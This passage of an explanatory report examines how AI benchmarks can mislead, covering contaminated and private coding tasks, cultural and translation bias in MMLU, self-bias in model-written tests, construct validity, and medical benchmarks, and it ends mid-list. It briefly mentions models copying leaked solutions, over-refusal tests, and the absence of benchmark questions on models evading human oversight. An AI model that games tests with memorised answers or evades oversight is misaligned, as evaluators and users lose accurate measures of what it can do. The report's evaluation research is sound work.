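A benchmark's makers can avoid memorised solutions by using only issues that programmers posted after a model's training ended. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the disguise lowered scores only on the older tasks. But once newer models train on these issues, the makers have to collect more. They also have to screen each new batch, because recent issues are just as likely to come with narrow tests. The first screening needed 93 developers, and more than two thirds of the 1,699 tasks failed. Scores from different months are also hard to compare if the tasks differ in difficulty.

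Keeping tasks private protects them for longer. Scale AI does this with its tasks built from start-ups' code. The best model scored 51.5% on these tasks in September 2026, according to the software company Morph, and 61.5% on the public tasks in the same set-up. Leaked public solutions could explain the ten-point gap, but GPT-5 already had a gap at least that large in 2025, when models were probably less able to exploit leaks, so much of the gap may exist because the private code is harder.

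Private tasks may not stay useful for longer, however. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and found that private benchmarks were as saturated as public ones. They conclude that makers should not rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would not have proved that secrecy helps, because about half of all the benchmarks were saturated, and at that rate four chosen at random would all escape saturation about 7% of the time.

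How quickly a benchmark saturates also doesn't show whether keeping it secret prevents contamination. Secrecy is meant to ensure that a high score reflects ability, and it can do that even if models saturate the benchmark just as quickly.

Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks and those with fewer items were more saturated. The link with size comes partly from their index, which divides the gap between the top models by a standard error that shrinks as the number of items grows. A larger benchmark therefore counts as less saturated even if the models have the same scores. Their advice doesn't depend on this result. They recommend that benchmark makers refresh the items regularly, perhaps by rotating hidden subsets, and decide before release when they will revise or retire the benchmark. Verified had no such rule, and developers kept advertising small gains on it until OpenAI intervened.

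The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for faults. Anyone can read the pylint test in Verified and see that it is unfair, because Verified draws its tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE", an internal benchmark, but nobody outside the company can inspect the benchmark's tasks.

### Who audits the auditor?

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has a stake in which benchmarks people trust. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in February that the company might have a strategic reason to retire Verified, because contaminated tasks can make rival models, especially open ones, look better. If Wombatech is right about the 80.3%, Anthropic had the best score on Pro when OpenAI withdrew its support.

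The main findings are still credible. OpenAI helped create Verified, and its own model showed the first signs of contamination. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions. Scale AI, which had good reason to defend Pro, then found similarly widespread faults. A commercial interest is more likely to have affected when the audits took place or which benchmarks they examined.

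OpenAI released only its overall finding on Pro, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, although it had published its verdict on each task in the original 2024 screening. With the individual verdicts for Pro, readers could calculate each model's score on the sound tasks alone, or check whether the tasks judged broken really were.

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that reports the results of manual review, any hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. The trail would also give a second score for any cleaner subset of the tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. The intended reader is someone like an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the product.

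An audit trail would have shown that director that some points depend on guessing a function's name, though it would not have repaired the pylint task. Making the trail public carries a risk, because a list of hidden requirements can end up in the next model's training data. The makers of a private benchmark could reduce this risk by publishing only totals for each kind of fault while a task is in use, and the details after they retire it. The risk is much smaller for public tasks, since their fixes and tests are already on GitHub.

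## Cultural and language bias in MMLU and Global-MMLU

A benchmark can distort a comparison between models even if every answer in its key is correct. One of MMLU's accounting questions asks how a certain implied warranty arises under the Sales Article of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is American commercial law. The key's answer is correct, but a Swahili translation of the question still tests American law, which an accountant in Nairobi has little reason to know. If two models are equally good at Swahili and at accounting, the one that has learned from more American legal text will probably score higher.

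Developers often translate MMLU and use the scores to show how well their models work in other languages. Such a score can mislead because the questions depend on knowledge of one culture, or because the translation changed their meaning. Better translation can fix only the second problem. Even if translated perfectly, a question about the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) would still test knowledge of American law.

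### Questions that assume one culture

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how much of MMLU depends on knowledge of this kind in *Global MMLU*. For 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, 200 professional and community annotators marked whether a correct answer requires cultural knowledge (such as the customs of a particular group), regional knowledge (such as local landmarks or laws) or dialect knowledge (such as the British use of "boot" for the trunk of a car). At least three people judged each question, and a tag counted if at least half of them applied it. The paper calls questions with any of these tags "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic".

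By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and 2% in science and mathematics. Among the questions that required regional knowledge, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags and African cultures for 1.1%, or about four questions.

Singh and colleagues also write that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures. This overstates their result, because the 28% includes questions about every region and culture. Questions that require knowledge of North America make up about 12% of the sample. The definition of cultural knowledge is also broad. The guidelines told annotators to include logical fallacies, though a philosophy student in Seoul probably learns the same fallacies as one in Chicago. And because the sample has 50 questions from every subject, large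 or small, the share for the whole of MMLU may be different.

### Translations that alter the question

Some MMLU questions require a model to judge whether an action is morally wrong. One French version translates "Wrong" as "Faux" ("false"), which turns a moral judgement into a factual one. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) reports this example, along with an arithmetic problem whose Slovenian translation changed feet to metres, so the calculation no longer worked. In both cases, a model had answered the English original correctly but the translated version incorrectly.

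Translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how translating a question separately from its options can reveal the answer through grammatical gender. If a French question ends with the feminine article "une" and only one of the options is a feminine noun, a model can pick that option without knowing the subject.

Singh and colleagues tried to reduce such errors when they built Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. They started with Google Translate rather than a language model, because a model tends to favour its own text. Paid professionals then checked questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and community contributors checked questions in 11 other languages. For ten more languages, the team used translations that OpenAI had commissioned from professionals. The remaining 16 have only machine translation.

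The professionals edited 38.5% of the questions and the community contributors edited 17.7%. Singh and colleagues warn that this difference probably reflects how much time and money each group had, so languages with fewer edits may have more errors left. *Recovered in Translation* documents four kinds of error in Global-MMLU's translations and in Okapi, an older set that ChatGPT translated.

Thellmann and colleagues used 651 translated questions and eight models to estimate how much translation errors lower scores. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in 63% of the translations. Models were about 7 percentage points less likely to answer those questions correctly, after allowing for whether they had solved the English versions. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The estimate is rough because the error locations GPT-5.2 marked agreed only moderately with those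 marked by professional translators.

They also conclude that translation errors hardly affect rankings, but their method could not have shown much else. Their statistical model assumes that an error has the same effect on every language model, so adjusting the scores for errors raises them all by similar amounts.

Singh and colleagues found that in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones, while Aya Expanse 32B, an open model built for many languages, did about equally well on both. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned their Yoruba mainly from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated benchmark overstates how well these two models handle Yoruba written by people.

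### Rankings on the two subsets

Singh and colleagues tested whether cultural content affects rankings by ranking 14 models in each language on the full sample, then on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic subsets. On average, 5.7 of the 14 models changed rank on the sensitive subset and 3.4 on the agnostic one. Most moved by one place. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank.

This is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it looks. The agnostic subset makes up 72% of the full sample, so the two are bound to rank models similarly. The sensitive subset has only 792 questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That is enough to change the order of models with close scores, and a random set of 792 questions would have changed some ranks too.

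The subsets also differ in their mix of subjects. The humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics together make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the agnostic ones. A model that is better at history than at algebra will therefore rank higher on the sensitive subset, regardless of what it knows about American culture.

The subject mix also explains why models scored higher on the sensitive questions, which one would expect to be harder. The large open models averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the agnostic ones. Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version, has equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions, drawn as evenly as possible from the same subjects. The models scored lower on the sensitive questions in that version.

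*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the group that examined translation errors, tested 29 models and found that their rankings on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic parts of translated MMLU were very similar. The models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, so the performance gaps between many of them were too large for their order to change.

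The rankings changed much more when Thellmann and colleagues compared translated MMLU with tests that people had written in Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. With 29 models there are 406 pairs. Agreement was highest, at 0.89, for tests that resemble a school curriculum, which means that about 22 pairs were in opposite orders. It was lowest, at 0.51, for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, where about 100 pairs were. SwedishFacts is also the only one of these tests without multiple-choice options, and this may account for some of the disagreement. But translated MMLU is clearly a much better guide to how models will do on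 Nordic and Baltic school exams than to what they know about Sweden.

### Benchmarks that a model wrote

Few people are available to write good test questions in Aymara or Luo, so developers may be tempted to generate them with a language model. This adds another source of bias if the same model is then tested on those questions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and then gave every test to all seven. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They compared this ratio with the one for a human-written benchmark:

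self-bias = (score ÷ average score on its own test) − (score ÷ average score on the human-written test)

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A self-bias of 0.103 means that a model that scores average on the human-written test scores about 10% above the average on its own test, or about 66% if the average is 60%. Contamination of the human-written tests can raise or lower the figure for any one model.

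Most of the bias came from wrong answer keys, and less from the choice of topics or the writing style. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and so earns a point. Another model checked the keys and flagged about 12% as wrong. If the model that wrote the test matches 80% of those wrong keys and an equally able model matches 20%, the first scores about 7 points higher.

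*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language and judged all three models' translations of them. Each model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank (1 is best) was 1.12 on its own benchmark and 1.67 on the other two. The same gap was 0.29 places for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini.

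Xu and colleagues then replaced the judges with an independent scoring program. This reduced the advantage to between 0.09 and 0.24 places, so the judges caused much of the bias but probably not all of it. The bias mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues think this is because models produce varied text in English but repetitive text in languages they handle poorly, and each model does best on its own repetitive text. If they are right, model-written tests are least reliable in the languages models handle poorly, which are also the languages that most need new tests.

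Other benchmarks show little or no bias of this kind. GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on the psychiatric cases it wrote for *MentalBench* (2026) and 36 to 37% on cases by two other models. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version numbers, found that no model had a significant advantage on questions from its own developer's models. Ordinary programs determined the answers in *SemVerBench*, which removes the main cause of bias that Yuan and colleagues identified. But each developer's models supplied only 60 questions, so the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point advantage.

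A bias can also be small on average but large for one model. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models operate online tools, models had an average advantage of 0.5 points on tasks created by their own family. GLM-5.1, however, scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Without its family's tasks, it would have been level with the third-place model instead of clearly second.

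Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias by combining questions from several models, having the models reword each other's questions, and showing each model the others' answers before it finalized the answer key. In mathematics, this cut the bias from 0.12 to 0.014 but used about 30% more tokens. A benchmark can also exclude each model's own tasks from its score, as *DynamicMCPBench* does in a second ranking, but then the models are no longer scored on the same tasks.

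### When local knowledge is a fair subject

A test can reasonably measure knowledge of one country. A law firm in Ohio wants a model that knows the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), and hardly anyone would call Denmark's citizenship test biased for asking about Denmark. The UCC question is a good item in a test of American commercial law, but if it contributes to a score that people read as a measure of ability in Swahili, the test lacks construct validity.

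Labelling the question as American would solve this problem for readers who look at the separate scores, but not for those who see only the average. Labels also cannot make up for missing questions. Four questions about African cultures are far too few to give a useful score.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) provides both the labels and the questions. The benchmark, published in November, has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly taken from local school, professional and licensing exams. It separates four kinds of knowledge. The scores below are for questions in their original language.

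| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, such as a law of physics | 81.1% | 78.7% | 77.0% |
| Answer depends on the country, such as a speed limit | 77.7% | 76.2% | 75.9% |
| Widely documented fact about a place | 86.4% | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Fact found mainly in local sources, such as a folk practice | 75.2% | 72.5% | 67.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every row. The gap between first and third is 5.2 points overall, but 1.8 points for rules that vary by country and 8.2 points for facts from local sources. The overall figure would therefore mislead someone choosing a model for either kind of question. They could reasonably ignore the difference if the model will explain speed limits, but not if it will be used for a guide to local traditions.

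GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. In a sample that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs for 76% of the questions, so some of the questions in the last row probably belong in a different row.

### What the corrections cost

Separate scores for culturally sensitive and agnostic questions are useful only if the questions are labelled reliably. Singh and colleagues needed at least 8,550 individual judgements to cover a fifth of MMLU. A model can label questions more cheaply, but it may not agree with human experts. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, used GPT-4o, which marked far more questions as culturally sensitive than human experts did. *MuBench* then deleted every question GPT-4o had marked. Deletion makes a test more neutral but also narrower. In Singh and colleagues' sample, deleting the sensitive questions would reduce the share of humanities questions from 23% to 10%.

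Balanced sampling separates the effect of culture from the effect of subject, but it leaves fewer questions. Global-MMLU Lite has 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions per language, so a score of 60% on either half has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. It also omits 14 subjects in which the sampled questions were either all sensitive or all agnostic.

Locally written questions are the only correction that adds knowledge MMLU lacks. *INCLUDE-2.0* takes them from existing exams, and *MSQA* (2026) builds factual questions from local sources. Collecting the material requires contributors in every country, but checking it can be cheap. For *The Masked Advantage* (2026), native speakers checked the questions and their translations at $15 an hour. This took about two hours per language, so each language cost about $30.

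The greater drawback is that scores in different languages are no longer comparable. A model that gets 80% in Estonian and 70% in Danish may be worse at Danish, or the Danish exams may be harder. Romanou and colleagues therefore also test each model on English translations of all the questions, but this reintroduces the risk of translation errors. On facts from local sources, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75.2% in the original languages to 63.3% in English. The model may recall such facts more easily in the language in which it learned them, or some of the meaning may have been lost in translation.

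GPT-5.5 produced those translations and was also one of the models tested, so the translations might have favoured it. There is no clear sign that they did. Its overall score fell by 6.2 points in English, compared with 8.5 for Gemini and 4.3 for Claude Opus 4.7.

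## Whether 445 benchmarks measure what they claim

To find faults of construct validity, such as a question about American law in a test of Swahili, an auditor has to ask which ability the benchmark's makers claim to measure and whether the questions depend on it. Checking the answers doesn't reveal these faults. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked such questions about 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*.

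### How the review worked

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed papers that clearly did not qualify, such as those that proposed no benchmark. A group of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

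One expert answered 21 questions about each paper, such as whether it defines the ability it tests and how its makers chose the items. The team reviewed 46 of the papers a second time, and agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this corresponds to matching answers for about 76% of the papers, so the shares below are rough.

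| What the experts recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability tested | 78.2% |
| The paper presents evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| The makers took at least some items from whatever data was easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% |
| The paper compares results with error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The third row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on such "convenience sampling" and another 27.0% relied on it partly, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total.

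A definition is of limited use if other researchers reject it. The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as is common for terms like "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had an explicit, widely accepted definition.

The 53.4% in the second row is based on a lenient criterion, because a paper could qualify just by suggesting that its design captures what users want. Comparing a benchmark's results with results from a more realistic setting would be much better evidence. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers did this, but the counts in their appendix show that most of these papers had benchmarks the experts already considered realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, made the comparison.

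The appendix also reports that, in all but 18 papers, the experts thought the claims stayed within the definition the paper used. If they are right, the exaggeration probably happens later, when companies and journalists quote the scores. The review can't confirm this, since it covers only conference papers and leaves out benchmarks that companies release themselves, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

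### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. A typical problem might be to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 70.

1. Define the ability. GSM8K's makers describe it as a probe of informal reasoning, and attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logic. Bean and colleagues would label how much of each skill every problem demands, so that evaluators can tell which one a model lacks.
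2. Measure nothing else. A model can reason correctly about the rolls and still multiply 12 by 8 wrongly. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but other evaluators may not. The grader could instead accept the expression 12 × 8 − 70 and do the sum itself.
3. Choose representative items. The makers gave their writers varied starting points and had people check the problems. Rewording some problems would also show whether a model depends on a particular phrasing.
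4. Admit the limits of reused data. GSM8K avoids this problem because its writers started from scratch. A benchmark that borrows from an exam taken without calculators inherits numbers that somebody chose to make the arithmetic easy, and may overstate how well a model handles awkward ones.
5. Prepare for contamination. The makers could have kept some problems secret and added a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. When other researchers wrote similar new problems, scores dropped significantly.
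6. Use statistics. The makers ran their models several times and reported how much the scores varied. This covers variation between runs, but leaves out the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of problems.
7. Analyse the errors. GSM8K's makers did not, but other researchers later sorted models' mistakes into types and used them to improve the models.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity. The makers explain how their problems improve on older sets in quality and size. They don't explain what school mathematics has to do with logical reasoning in general.

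Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. Citing it as evidence of logical reasoning is a problem, because a model that can solve school mathematics problems may be unable to spot a bad argument in a contract.

The recommendations are sensible, but they rest on the team's reading and discussion. Bean and colleagues did not test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations measure abilities better. One way to test a benchmark directly is to compare its ranking of models with other benchmarks' rankings of the same models.

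### Agreement between tests

Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s, because they can't observe traits like depression directly. A new depression questionnaire should give much the same results as established ones (convergent validity) and agree much less with a test of something unrelated, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). If its scores correlate strongly with vocabulary scores, it may be measuring how well patients understand the questions.

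In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks: 17 that test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 that test aspects of safety such as bias and privacy. They labelled each benchmark with the ability or behaviour its makers say it measures, grouping similar descriptions. They then ran 53 models from 31 families on all the benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

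For each pair of benchmarks, the team calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of the models. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If two tests rank five models identically except that first and second place are swapped, the correlation is 0.9.

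Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four were saturated, with the best model less than 5% of the scoring range ahead of the median model. On the other four, the team suspected that the models' order depended on whether they wrote their answers in the expected form, because the rankings disagreed with those of HELM, an earlier Stanford project that had shown models a few solved examples first. This check is crude, since only three models appeared in both studies and they can be ranked in only six orders. But the suspected fault is plausible, and is the same one that causes a model to lose marks for answering "$4.00" instead of "4".

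### Which tests failed

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, three groups of safety tests failed to converge: tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests, and of detecting unsafe content. Within each group, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero, so a model that ranked high on one could easily rank low on another.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that the individual tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several different things and Desai and colleagues chose the labels themselves. Either way, a buyer who sees a good result on one bias test has little evidence of how the model will do on another.

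Capability tests had the opposite problem. Tests of reasoning agreed with each other, but they agreed about as closely with tests of knowledge. The team confirmed this with individual answers, using a standard model from educational testing that gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, separate abilities should have helped more for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. They helped slightly less.

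This may reflect the choice of models more than the tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed a public leaderboard and found that the main ability behind the scores was largely a stand-in for model size. A model with 685 billion parameters will usually beat one with half a billion at both reasoning and knowledge, so the two kinds of test will produce similar rankings of models that vary this much in size, even if they measure different things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. Models of similar size might show a clearer difference between the two kinds of test.

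Refusal tests were easy to distinguish from tests of "over-refusal", which researchers designed to catch models so cautious that they turn down harmless requests. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, so these labels seem accurate.

BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, fared worse. In one of its items, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. BBQ's ranking of the models correlated more closely with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model, and a model could improve that result by reasoning better, without becoming less biased in other situations.

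Sometimes a test's form predicted its agreement with other tests better than its subject did. Results on BBQ's gender questions agreed more with results on its race questions than with results on gender questions from other benchmarks. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. Tests in which another language model judges free-form answers formed a separate group, so some of their agreement may reflect the kinds of answers that such models tend to score highly.

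### Exams and patients

Checking whether a benchmark is relevant to real use requires comparing its scores with results in practice, not just with other benchmarks. Medicine keeps records that make this possible, and it has benchmarks that need checking. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 56 medical benchmarks and found that half followed no formal medical standard, such as the codes that hospitals use for diseases. The benchmarks' makers often preferred exam questions to clinical data because exam questions are easier to get.

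In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) checked MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes from a large hospital in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis. They then tested whether models could reach the doctor's decision from the notes.

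| Model | Score on MedQA | Score on hospital cases |
|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% |

Llama 3 went from sixth place to first and GPT-4 from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but Spearman's correlation for these seven models is almost exactly zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, so its score may reflect its willingness to answer more than its medical knowledge. Excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.1. Still, seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation.

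They also looked at each model's score on hospital cases that matched questions it had answered correctly. If MedQA predicted performance well, this score should have been close to 100%. For GPT-4 it was 29%, compared with 28% on all cases. The other models scored 3 to 14 points higher on the matched cases than on all cases. The scores must be low partly because the exam is multiple choice and gives a tidy summary of the patient, while hospital notes contain a lot of irrelevant detail. The matching was also loose, because two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common.

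A model that can produce the right answer may still not help a patient find it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, then named conditions that might explain it and decided what sort of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

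When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the rate fell to 66 to 73%, often because participants left out important symptoms. Participants who had used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so they left out about half or more of the relevant suggestions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

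MedQA scores did not predict how well the participants did. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients played by GPT-4o were not a good substitute for the participants either. They did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to the participants' success.

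These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing symptoms. A higher MedQA score would not show that they are, because MedQA gives the model all the relevant facts at the start. MedQA may be a reasonable test of medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge was not what held these participants back.

### Gaps in coverage

A test can also lack validity because it leaves out most of what it should cover. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice lists abilities and tendencies that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should evaluate because they could lead to large-scale harm. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam, into the Code's 22 categories. The model's sorting had agreed well with that of experts on a sample of 597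 questions.

Coverage was very uneven. Nearly nine in ten questions had some connection with harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four main risks. The other three, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, each accounted for less than 2% of questions. Five categories, including evading human oversight and automating AI research, had no questions.

The large numbers mean less than they seem to. Prandi and colleagues treat a wrong answer to a factual question as a sign of hallucination, and hallucination as part of manipulation, so an ordinary history question can count towards coverage of manipulation risk. Gemini also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam. These questions make up more than half of the supposed coverage of weapons risks. Only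 17 questions in the collection were about knowledge of such weapons.

The collection contains 115,700 questions from MMLU, although the benchmark itself has only 15,908. The rest are probably practice questions that come with the dataset, and nobody reports scores on those. Almost all the bias questions come from BBQ, and model rankings on BBQ match those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests.

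The small numbers are more convincing, because sorting mistakes are unlikely to have hidden thousands of questions about evading oversight. But they apply only to these six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio's tests of hazardous biology, although their survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both use them. Developers also commission confidential evaluations. A regulator therefore can't conclude that nobody tests for these dangers, but should give a high MMLU score almost no weight as evidence about them.

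### Prediction without a definition

Many users of benchmarks don't care whether reasoning is a distinct ability. An insurer that wants a model to sort claims needs a test on which the models that score well also sort claims well. A test could meet this need even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), by contrast, calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. It relies partly on Bean and colleagues' review, which doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Nearly half of the papers in the review gave no evidence of validity, but a test can work well even if its makers haven't shown why.

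*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), an analysis of twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard, gives some support to the insurer's position. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with several steps. Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The four work-like tests did not form a factor of their own, so by the usual criterion they do not measure a distinct ability.

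Zhu then hid each of these four tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using the 96 model configurations that had all twelve scores. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one general factor did, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The scores therefore contained useful information that a single measure of ability would miss, even though the work-like tests had failed the check for distinctness. But the gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The result also doesn't show that any of these tests predicts performance in a job, because Zhu predicted only benchmark scores.

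In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) used a more demanding target of eight tasks that require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what somebody falsely believes. They gave 23 models these tasks and four popular tests of common sense. They then checked whether the common-sense scores helped predict task performance in a family of models they had left out, after accounting for model size and scores on unrelated tests. The scores helped consistently with only a few tasks, mainly false beliefs and judging whether a series of physical events is possible, and were little use for sarcasm. Some tasks had fewer than 100 items, so random error may have hidden weaker relations.

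Gevers and Daelemans also tried revised versions of the four tests, in which researchers had removed or reworded bad questions. Gevers had helped with one of the revisions. Three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had, and the revised tests were no better at predicting performance on the tasks. Correcting a benchmark makes its scores more accurate but can't make its questions more relevant to those tasks.

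The insurer's argument therefore holds if somebody has checked the prediction for the use in question. A hospital could do this with its own records without settling what medical reasoning is. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals do so and publish only the results, so that patient data stays within the hospital. Hospitals would need to repeat the check, because a relation that held for last year's models may fail once developers train for the test. A good account of the underlying abilities might keep predictions accurate for longer. When Kearns separated model size from ability and allowed for measurement error, the resulting estimates predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that did neither.

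For some of the dangers in the Code of Practice, there is hardly any evidence to check a prediction against. Unlike a hospital with thousands of past diagnoses, a regulator has very few cases of models that evaded human oversight in ordinary use, and does not want to wait for more. A test for that danger therefore needs a clear definition of evading oversight and an argument that its tasks capture it.

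## How much data is enough for training and for testing

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more data or for better data, and the practitioners in the 2024 survey disagreed about which matters more. For training sets, researchers can test this directly by training the same model on different selections of text with the same number of tokens and comparing the results.

### Rating text before training

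*DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rates documents so that developers can train on the best ones. To avoid relying on human intuition about good text, the team took the 2% of documents with the highest perplexity and the 2% with the lowest, and asked GPT-4 what made them so hard or so easy to predict. After several rounds of revision, they had 13 criteria, such as accuracy, coherence, originality and consistent style. A 14th, the overall score, sums up the rest.

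GPT-4 only explained why some text is unusual. It can't observe what another model learns from that text, so Peng and colleagues overstate its role when they describe this as having the model identify what benefits it. The criteria were guesses that only a training experiment could confirm, and the team ran a five-step experiment to test them.

1. GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on every criterion and assigned each to one of 15 fields, such as law or medicine. This cost $13,858.
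2. The team trained DataMan, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4's ratings.
3. DataMan rated a corpus of 447 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and scientific papers.
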